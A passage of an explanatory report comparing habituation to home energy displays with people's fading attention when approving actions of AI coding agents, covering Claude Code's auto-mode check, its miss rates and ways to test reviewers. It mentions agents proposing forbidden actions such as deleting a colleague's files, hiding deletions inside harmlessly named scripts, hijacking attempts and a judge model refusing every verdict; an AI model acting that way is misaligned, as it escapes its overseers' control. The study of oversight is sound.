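The loss within each day was larger than that suggests, because people recovered some of it overnight. They lost an estimated 0.76 of a resting point between the first and fourth viewing and regained 0.37 by the next day, so they started each day about 0.4 lower than the last. Activity in parts of the brain that process images also recovered overnight, but by the fifth day this recovery was no longer detectable.

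The second experiment measured behavior. For three working weeks, students downloaded and rated three apps a day from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app wanted. The researchers had told the students to refuse any app that asked for one of four risky permissions, such as recording audio at any time, and had used a quiz to check that they knew all four.

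The students saw just under five warnings a day, more than a third of them risky. Of the 102 students in the analysis, 55 chosen at random saw warnings that always looked the same, while the other 47 saw warnings whose colours, symbols or animation changed from one to the next.

| Warning design | Risky apps refused at the start | Risky apps refused after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Same look every time | 87% | 55% |
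| Changing look | 87% | 76% |

Both groups started at the same level, so the new design didn't make the warning more effective at first. It slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The energy trials with comparisons or goals could hardly ever show this kind of slowing. Three weeks is too short to tell whether people eventually get used to the changes too.

Habituation may not explain the whole drop in the first group. Students who accepted a risky app saw nothing bad happen, and could reasonably conclude that the warning was exaggerated. They may also have tired of the daily task. But both groups had these experiences, so the 21-point gap between them is better evidence than the drop that the warning's unchanging look mattered.

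The odds of refusing a risky app were also about twice as high after at least a day without warnings. That estimate is rough and statistically significant at the usual threshold only with a one-sided test, but it agrees with the recovery in the first experiment.

*What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017), the earlier paper on the scanner experiment, concludes that single-session studies are valid stand-ins for longer ones. That makes Anthropic's result more relevant to daily use, at least for the general pattern. But if people partly recover overnight, a tester who would catch 5% at the end of one session may do better the next morning.

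Routine messages can weaken the response to important ones even if the two have different purposes. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments in which people who had got used to ordinary notifications carried that habit over to security warnings. Making the warnings look different or require a different response reduced the effect. Anthropic's testers saw the dangerous command in an ordinary prompt, with neither of these differences.

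### Drivers who supervise a car

Driving with partial automation is much like overseeing an AI agent. The car steers and keeps its distance, but the driver has to notice its mistakes. For *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Reagan, Teoh and colleagues lent ten volunteers a Volvo with such a system, Pilot Assist, and filmed them. The longer they used it, the more likely they were to handle a phone or take both hands off the wheel.

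*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) added two more groups. The table gives the share of motorway driving time that drivers spent using a phone or the car's controls, eating, grooming themselves or doing something similar. Group A is the original ten.

| Group | Pilot Assist, weeks 1 and 2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3 and 4 | Manual driving, weeks 1 and 2 | Manual driving, weeks 3 and 4 |
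|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| C (9 drivers) | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% |

Groups A and B were more attentive with Pilot Assist than without it at first, and less attentive two weeks later. This is weak evidence of growing complacency because the groups hardly used the system. In the last two weeks, group A drove with it for a total of 1.0 hour and group B for 0.6 hours. Group B was distracted for 24.7% of that time, or about nine minutes spread over ten drivers. Group B's odds of distraction rose by a factor of 4.4, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 16.

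Group C's drivers used the system for 26 hours and were distracted about a third of the time from the beginning. They had a newer version of the software, drove more, and received training that emphasised the system's benefits. Any of these could explain the difference. They may also have become complacent within the first few days, which a comparison of two-week periods would miss.

Some published figures overstate the change over time. A correction to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's news article *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) states that the original drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month as at the start. In the later tables, the odds rose by a factor of 9.6 over time, and the ratio of 17 is between Pilot Assist and manual driving in the last two weeks.

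These trials recorded what drivers did with their hands and attention, which is engagement in the terms of the energy trials. They did not record whether drivers missed a hazard.

### When sending everything to a person is worse

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses a simulation to argue that asking for a person's approval more often can hurt, because each request tires the reviewer a little and makes the next one less likely to get a careful reading. Many safety rules assume that asking more often can only help.

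The model has a guard and a reviewer. The guard, an AI model, gives each action a risk score, sends those above a threshold to the reviewer and lets the rest run. The reviewer is perfect up to a certain number of reviews, called the capacity. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − capacity),

and it never falls below 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, 70% at the 40th and 20% from the 65th on.

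A dangerous action can therefore get through if the guard lets it run without review, or if the reviewer is too tired to notice the danger. A lower threshold reduces the first kind of miss and increases the second. Turan ran the model on 125 actions at different thresholds to find what share to send for review so that the fewest dangerous ones got through.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to send | Dangerous actions that get through at the best share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard sends everything |
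|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending everything is worse in every row. But as Turan says, this follows directly from the assumed curve, and no data on real reviewers went into it. If the reviewer instead caught 60% of dangerous actions however many actions they had already reviewed, sending everything would always be best, because each dangerous action sent would have a 60% chance of being stopped, compared with no chance if it were allowed to run without review.

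The best shares are also specific to this set of actions. Turan deliberately chose hard cases and labelled 83 of the 125 as needing approval or blocking, so a guard that sent only a tenth of the actions for review would have let most of those 83 through. If nearly all actions were harmless, as in ordinary use, the best share would probably be much lower.

Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of how much the effect might matter with real people. A reviewer who stops 17% of dangerous commands in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that would stop 11% on average over 100 prompts, if the dangerous ones were spread evenly. If a filter removed 50 harmless prompts and no dangerous ones, the reviewer would stop 17%. That gain would disappear if the filter also let more than about a third of the dangerous commands run unseen.

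A lighter workload could help, but on these numbers reviewers would still miss most dangerous commands. Fatigue can lower performance much more for Turan's reviewer, who starts out perfect, than for one who starts at 17%.

Some AI companies already send very little to human reviewers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automatic monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of its agents' work a week, and people review about 50 of them. Fatigue from the number of items is unlikely to be the main risk there. A dangerous action is much more likely to be missed because the filters never pass it to a person.

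Yan's experiment gives a reason to doubt that fewer prompts always lead to closer reading. In another condition, 35 participants chose in advance whether the assistant could always do, could never do or had to ask about each of four kinds of action. They mostly chose "ask". They then saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but approved 67% of the overreaching actions in those prompts, compared with 40% among people who saw every action.

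Some of that gap arose because people who had chosen "never" for a category no longer got prompts for those actions. But the rule-setters also blocked fewer overreaching actions overall, about 40% against 60%, even counting the automatic refusals. Yan recruited some of the rule-setters later than the other participants, so the groups were not fully random. Setting rules may have made people feel that they had already made the risky decisions, though the experiment did not test this.

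## Which design lessons carry over from energy displays to AI agent review

Households and reviewers both get tired of looking, but they differ in four ways that affect which remedies will work.

A household that finds out in January that its tumble dryer is expensive to run can still rely on that in June, because a home changes slowly. Coding agents change within weeks. Between 26 August and 12 November 2026, Claude Code went from version 2.1.246 to 2.1.322, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) needed a new round of corrections. What a reviewer learned about an agent's typical mistakes in summer may be wrong by autumn.

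An energy meter also records every saving, but nothing records the faults a reviewer misses, so a company that wants to know whether its reviewers have got worse has to start measuring their performance before it declines.

Energy displays show households their own energy use, so when the evening reading is high, somebody usually knows that the heater is on. A household that skips a week of checking loses at most a week's savings. People who review AI agents look for rare faults in work they didn't do, and a reviewer who skips an hour may miss the only dangerous action of the month.

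Finally, nobody can order a household to look at its display, whereas employers pay reviewers and hold them accountable. An employer can schedule, train, test and replace its reviewers, but an energy company can't do any of this with its customers. Employers can also set output targets that reward quick approvals.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that people overseeing agents need to know what the system can do, see its actions, control it, and be able to step in before a small error spreads. An energy display only has to let households see their energy use, because they already control their appliances, but a person reviewing an agent's work may lack all four.

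### Turning what review finds into rules

The energy savings that lasted best needed no attention. In Brandon and colleagues' study of house moves, about half of the saving from Opower's letters stayed in the building after the residents left. The closest equivalent for a reviewer is a standing rule. A reviewer who catches an agent about to overwrite a shared copy of the code can reject that command and try to catch the next one, or write a rule that blocks all such commands.

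This lesson carries over almost unchanged to rules that block actions. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code applies a user's deny rules in every mode, including the one that skips nearly all other checks. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories on Anthropic's website, reports that engineers at the self-driving company Nuro use deny rules to block commands that delete a folder and everything in it.

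Rules that allow actions need more care than rules that block them, because an overly broad block rule soon gets noticed when it stops people's work, while an overly broad allow rule causes no visible problem until something goes wrong. Many of the standing allow rules that Claude Code users have written are too broad. People probably wrote some of them because they were tired of prompts, and a rule written for that reason can stay in force as long as a well-considered one. Allow rules should therefore be narrow, and it would make sense for them to expire when the agent gets a major update.

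Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, measured how much a clear rule can help. They gave three coding agents 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs or deleting old files, each with fixed limits on what the agent was allowed to change. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the product's automatic check approved it.

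The three agents proposed 143 actions outside the permitted sets. In 132 cases, nothing in the user's request or the material the agent had read ruled out the action. The researchers then added one sentence to each request, for example that the agent could delete only files belonging to this user and this project, and reran the same checks on the same recorded actions.

| Product | Forbidden actions approved, original request | Forbidden actions approved, with the rule | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, with the rule |
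|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The checks missed fewer forbidden actions and also blocked fewer harmless ones, which is unusual because a stricter check normally blocks more harmless actions. When the agents started the tasks from the beginning with the rules in place, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs, so there was nothing for the checks to block.

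These results are close to a best case, because Yang and colleagues derived the rules from the answer key, while real users don't know in advance which limits will matter. In Yan's experiment, people who chose rules before the assistant started work blocked fewer overreaching actions than people who judged each action as it came up. Rules written after a reviewer catches a real mistake probably work better than rules guessed in advance, though neither study tested this.

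Rules also cover only the faults someone has thought of. Insulation saves heat whatever the residents do, but a rule against deleting folders won't stop an agent from posting a password online.

### Saving attention for plans and irreversible steps

In Jessoe and Rapson's Connecticut trial, the utility told households when electricity would be expensive, so they did not have to watch their displays all summer. Reviewers could likewise ignore most of an agent's actions and look closely at a few. The lesson needs some changes, because a price rise has a known start time, but somebody has to work out which of an agent's actions are dangerous.

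It is usually easier to judge whether an action can be undone than whether it is a mistake. Claude Code's automatic mode lets the agent edit files inside the project folder without any check, because developers keep earlier versions and can restore them. Sending an email, making a payment or deleting a live database is harder to undo. But an agent can put a deletion inside a script with a harmless name, so Anthropic instructs its check to evaluate what a script would do, not just the command that starts it.

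Some experienced users already divide their attention this way. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who normally relies on the automatic check but verifies each step by hand when the agent works on live systems. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set the check not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these examples as success stories, so they show that people can work this way but not how many mistakes it prevents.

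Reviewing only the actions that can't be undone also makes harmful ones a larger share of what the reviewer reads, which matters because people miss more of what they rarely see. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, five of them harmful. Fifty can't be undone, including four of the harmful ones. A reviewer who reads everything sees one harmful action in 200, while a reviewer who reads only those fifty sees one in 12 or 13. The fifth harmful action goes unreviewed, but it can be undone if somebody notices it in time.

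A plan also gives reviewers early notice, so they can object to a deletion before the agent has built three hours of work around it. Households in Connecticut likewise responded more to a day's notice than to half an hour's. Since the agent may depart from its plan, approving the plan should not count as approving every irreversible step that follows. Anthropic found a similar problem in its own check. In most of the misses the company examined, the check identified the danger but treated a vague request, such as "clean up the PR", as permission for something much more drastic.

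### Bringing reviewers back

A household can stop using its energy display once it has learned what it needed. That lesson does not carry over to agent review, because a reviewer who has learned how an agent behaves still has to catch the next fault.

The schedule of the letters does carry over, with changes. Opower's letters came only monthly or quarterly and were still producing savings after several years. Students in Vance and colleagues' study were better at refusing risky apps after at least a day without warnings. Both results suggest that reviewing AI agents in periods separated by breaks is better than reviewing them continuously.

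The letters brought new figures, or at least a new month's comparison, so reviewers also need something new when they return. Changing the appearance only slowed the decline in Vance and colleagues' experiment, so a short list of what the agent got wrong last month, or a sample of its work under a new version, might be more useful. Participants in the Dutch PowerPlayer pilot said they would look at their display again when buying an appliance. An update to the agent is a similar occasion, and a company could require closer review for the first week or two after each update.

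In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report commissioned by the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) suggest reserving a proportion of decisions for people to make themselves. This keeps their skills up and shows what the work looks like without the agent's framing.

Rotation is harder to judge, because Yu and colleagues propose limiting how many of an agent's pull requests any one person reviews but did not test this. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, advanced programmers fixed far more silent mistakes than beginners, so a company that replaces a tired expert with a newcomer may lose more to inexperience than it gains from alertness. It makes more sense to rotate among people who know the code and have each of them write down what they found. Residents who moved house took their energy-saving habits with them, and reviewers who move on likewise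 take what they have learned unless it has become a rule.

### Goals and comparisons based on detection

Comparing households with their neighbours produced larger savings in several trials, but showing reviewers how their approval rates compare with their colleagues' would probably be a mistake. It could cause a boomerang effect like the one Schultz and colleagues reported among light energy users in San Marcos. A careful reviewer who rejects 8% of prompts and learns that colleagues reject 3% may conclude that they are being fussy.

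High approval rates can also influence the agents. Mitchell and colleagues describe a loop that could arise, without anyone intending it, when developers train agents on people's approvals. Tired reviewers approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, the developer treats these approvals as signs of good work, and training makes the next version's summaries even easier to skim.

The lesson carries over only if the comparison uses the detection rate, measured with seeded test cases. Reviewers would also have to see how many harmless items they reject, because rejecting everything gives a detection rate of 100%.

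Even then, comparing individuals is mostly a comparison of luck. Suppose ten reviewers would each catch 60% of bad items in the long run, and each has met 20 test cases. The standard error of each score is

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 20) = 0.11,

or 11 percentage points, so the best and worst of the ten would typically differ by more than 30 points even though they are equally good. A team's combined score is much more reliable, and it would also be less threatening. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers may end up using the data to evaluate performance.

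The evidence for goals is even weaker. Families in Becker's study saved electricity when they had a hard goal and frequent feedback, but Löschel and colleagues found no savings from self-set goals. A team could reasonably set itself a target detection rate, but the energy trials give little reason to expect that this would keep people attentive for months.

### Changing what happens when nobody looks

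Some of the most durable results came from the energy trials that required people to do the least. In Sacramento, for example, few households opted out after being enrolled automatically. The comparable design choice for AI agents is whether an action runs, stops or waits when no person reviews it.

Claude Code changed its default method of reviewing actions during 2026. Until then, it asked by default for the user's approval before every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). That announcement, on 24 March, introduced an "auto mode" in which a second AI model checks actions in place of the user. Anthropic made the mode available to all users in July. From 14 August, new sessions on its main individual and team plans started in auto mode unless the user had chosen a different default. A later version extended this to interactive terminal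 sessions on every plan. Sessions started by a script, and those under a configuration for American health-privacy rules, still begin with manual approval, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps.

The check has two stages: a fast filter that gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking, and a slower model that re-examines only what the filter has flagged. Of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the filter alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. The check reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's explanations, so a persuasive justification can't influence the verdict. When the check blocks an action, the agent tries another approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session,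 the program hands control back to the user, or ends the run if nobody is there.

#### The case for the change

The main evidence is Anthropic's tester experiment, in which people stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands and the check stopped 89%. Users may do worse than the testers, because a quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts switched off. If people in the other sessions did as well as the testers, the average across all sessions would be about 10%.

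The low rate of false blocks matters because people override defaults that bother them, as they did with the Californian thermostats. Developers can switch out of auto mode with a keystroke, and they would probably do so as quickly as the thermostat users did if it wrongly blocked them several times an hour.

The case for auto mode is less clear for people who do read their approval prompts. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action, and it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

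#### The check misses some dangers

The check misses a much larger share of some kinds of dangerous actions than of others. The first four rows of the table come from Anthropic, and the last from Yang and colleagues. The tests used different versions of the check.

| Dangerous actions | Number | Share the check missed |
|---|---|---|
| Generated attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Attacks designed by Apollo Research, an outside safety company | not published | 7% |
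| Plainly dangerous commands from the tester experiment | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real actions that employees refused or that somebody flagged later | 52 | 17% |
| Actions beyond limits that the user had not stated | 24 | 42–67% in three runs |

The check does worst when an action is wrong only because of what the user meant, which a careful user would know but the check has to infer. The two highest figures are also the least precise, because they come from only 52 and 24 cases. The 17% may be too low, because its 52 cases include only harmful actions that somebody noticed.

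Anthropic also reports that none of 720 attempts to hijack its latest models through hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. This is good news about the models but little evidence of how well the check works, because only 0.09% of such attempts succeeded with all the checks switched off.

Automatic approval also moves some of the review to a later stage. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests. Part of this may be because productive developers were more eager to adopt it. To the extent that the mode is responsible, colleagues have more finished work to review. At the company He and colleagues studied, extra pull requests mostly led to more approvals without comment.

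#### Someone has to review the check

A program that replaces a reviewer also needs review, and counting only the forbidden actions it misses can be misleading. When Yang and colleagues replaced the model in Claude Code's check with a stronger one, the number of forbidden actions the check missed fell from 10 of 24 to 1. But the stronger model had refused to give a verdict on all 197 actions that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On another set of 224 permitted actions, the number wrongly blocked rose from 23 to 134.

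Reid and colleagues also warn that an AI model used as a judge may make the same mistakes as the system it judges. Claude Code's check is a Claude model, so testing it with another Claude model could miss the mistakes they share. So people have to write or confirm at least some of the test cases.

An automated check is much easier to test than a person. An engineer can run the same thousand cases through it after every update, whereas a person may remember the cases or take more care when observed. Auditing a small random sample of real approvals is less useful. If one approved action in 1,000 is harmful, an auditor who examines 300 has a 74% chance of finding no harmful ones (0.999^300).

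The lesson about defaults therefore carries over, as long as somebody tests the check regularly and the default for doubtful actions is strict. Claude Code, for example, has a mode for unattended scripts that refuses any action that would normally require a prompt. People stay with bad defaults too, as some households in Sacramento did.

### How many test cases it takes to see a decline

Most energy trials that failed to detect fading savings were too small or too short to do so. A company that tests its reviewers can make the same mistake, so it should work out beforehand how many seeded test cases it needs.

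Suppose a team catches 60% of bad items in its first month, and its managers want to know if this falls to 40% six months later. They want a statistical test with the usual 5% threshold that counts a change in either direction, and an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. With p₁ and p₂ as the two detection rates, the number of cases needed in each period is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

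The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The terms in square brackets measure how much chance affects the two scores, and the last term is the size of the fall. For a fall from 60% to 40%,

n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.24) ÷ 0.04 = 94.1,

so the team needs about 95 cases in each period. The table applies the formula to other falls, including the one that Anthropic saw among its testers within a session.

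| Detection rate at first | Detection rate later | Cases needed in each period |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 20 |
| 80% | 60% | 79 |
| 60% | 40% | 95 |
| 17% | 5% | 103 |
| 60% | 50% | 385 |

Detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as many cases. A team with 20 cases in each period would miss a fall from 60% to 40% about three times out of four, and might then report that its reviewers were as attentive as before.

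Test cases also have to stay rare, or reviewers will see so many bad items that they become more watchful than usual. Evans and colleagues kept cancer at about 1% of the mammograms in their clinic. If test cases make up 1% of a reviewer's queue, 95 of them require 9,500 items. A reviewer who handles 100 items a day would need 95 working days, or about four and a half months, for a single period. Ten reviewers together would need two weeks. So most companies can measure the detection rate only for the team, and can't tell for certain which reviewers have stopped reading.

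The managers should also assign the cases to the two periods at random, because a harder set in the second would look like a decline. Each reviewer should get a similar number of cases in both periods, or a change in who does most of the reviewing could be mistaken for a change in how well people review. A few newcomers should get the same cases in the second period, as an approximate control group. If the newcomers catch 60% while the experienced reviewers catch 40%, time spent reviewing is a likely cause of the decline. If both groups catch 40%, the cause is more likely to be something they share, such as a longer queue.

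Reid and colleagues suggest another way to obtain test cases, by having people re-examine past decisions with plenty of time. The difference between what they find and what reviewers caught under normal pressure shows how much reviewers miss because of that pressure.

### Which proposed remedies have evidence

Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty remedies for reviewers' declining attention in their position paper. They mark a few as new proposals and take the others from earlier research, most of it on other kinds of work. The table gives some of the main remedies, with the closest evidence for each.

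| Remedy | Closest evidence | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's | Experiments with AI advice | Whether it still works after weeks of use |
| Breaks and limits on session length | Vance and colleagues' warnings, which people heeded more after a day off | How long a break has to be |
| Periods of doing the task by hand | A flight simulator experiment | Whether it helps people who review code or commands |
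| Planted faults, with a break or retraining for those who miss them | Evans and colleagues' mammograms, which measured misses | Whether the break or retraining improves detection |
| A reviewer who doesn't benefit from approving the work | Arguments about incentives | How much better such a reviewer does, and at what cost |
| Tracking whether reviewers ask more questions as the stakes rise | None, as this is a new proposal | Whether it predicts missed faults |
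| Tracking whether the agent's style changes as reviewers tire | None, as this is a new proposal | Whether it happens |

The flight simulator experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) is the most encouraging of these. After taking over an automated task for ten minutes, people noticed more of the automation's failures than people who had only monitored it. But it was a laboratory study that lasted only hours, and coding agents do far more of the job than that automation did.

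Remedies that force people to think have a drawback too. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI. Reviewers who dislike a safeguard may look for a way around it, as many Claude Code users did with permission prompts. An employer, unlike an energy company, can forbid workarounds, but a reviewer required to type a reason for every approval can still type the same reason every time.

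Other proposals rely on measures that are easy to misread. Yu and colleagues suggest a second look at the work of anyone who approves many items in a row, but long runs are normal where nearly everything deserves approval. A careful reviewer who rejects 3% of prompts, with the rejections spread at random, has a 22% chance of approving any given fifty in a row (0.97 to the power of 50). Reviewers approve pull requests much less readily, so a long run there would be stronger evidence of careless review.

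Workload limits are among the easier remedies to apply. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum number of reviews per person and slowing or pausing the less important agents when the queue exceeds it. Most companies instead let reviewers speed up. The energy trials offer little guidance on this because households had no queue of items to review.

### Is falling scrutiny just justified trust?

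Someone could object that none of this is necessary. People check a reliable tool less, and they are usually right to. Few people verify a calculator's sums, for example. If agents make fewer mistakes every month, reviewers who read every line as closely as they did a year ago are wasting their time, and a falling detection rate may be sensible.

The objection is partly right. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly measure the quality of the agents' code, so they can't rule out the objection for the reviewers they studied. Reading less is often the right response to routine work that is easy to undo, and it frees time for riskier steps.

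But trust has to match the evidence, and reviewers seldom have enough evidence about rare dangers. Someone who has carefully read 1,000 actions and found nothing wrong can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 are harmful. At 100 actions a day, that could still mean one harmful action every three or four days. Someone who approved the same 1,000 without reading them has learned much less, because an unnoticed harmful action looks the same as a harmless one. A calculator's user, by contrast, would soon discover a wrong sum because the bill would be wrong.

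Evidence about an agent's reliability also goes out of date. A reviewer who has good reason to trust last month's version with small bug fixes may have no reason yet to trust the new version with a payment system.

Mitchell and colleagues answer a related objection, that people will learn how far to trust agents just as they learned to judge search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. They also doubt people will have time to adapt, because agents are changing so quickly.

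Managers can test whether reviewers' trust in an agent is justified. If the detection rate falls from 60% to 40%, the share of bad items that get through rises from 40% to 60%, so the number that get through stays the same only if bad items have become a third rarer (0.4 ÷ 0.6 is two thirds). A company can check this by having experienced people re-examine a random sample of all the agent's work from both periods, with no time pressure and without knowing the first reviewer's decision. If the agent has improved, they will find fewer faults in the later sample. This is practical for pull requests, where faults are common enough to count. Dangerous commands may occur only once in thousands of actions, so even a large sample would probably contain none, and a company would have to rely on seeded test cases and on rules that block the worst actions outright.
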